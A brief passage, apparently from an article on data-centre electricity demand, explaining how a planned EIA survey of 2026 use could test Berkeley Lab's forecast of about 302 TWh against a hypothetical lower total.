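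The EIA's survey, if it goes ahead in 2027, could provide the first good opportunity to check these forecasts. It will collect figures for 2026, when the Berkeley reference case implies use of about 302 TWh. If the survey total, adjusted for the small sites it leaves out, were 250 TWh, or 17% less, and the forms also gave each site's computer capacity, analysts could see whether the laboratory had counted too many servers or overestimated how heavily they were used.
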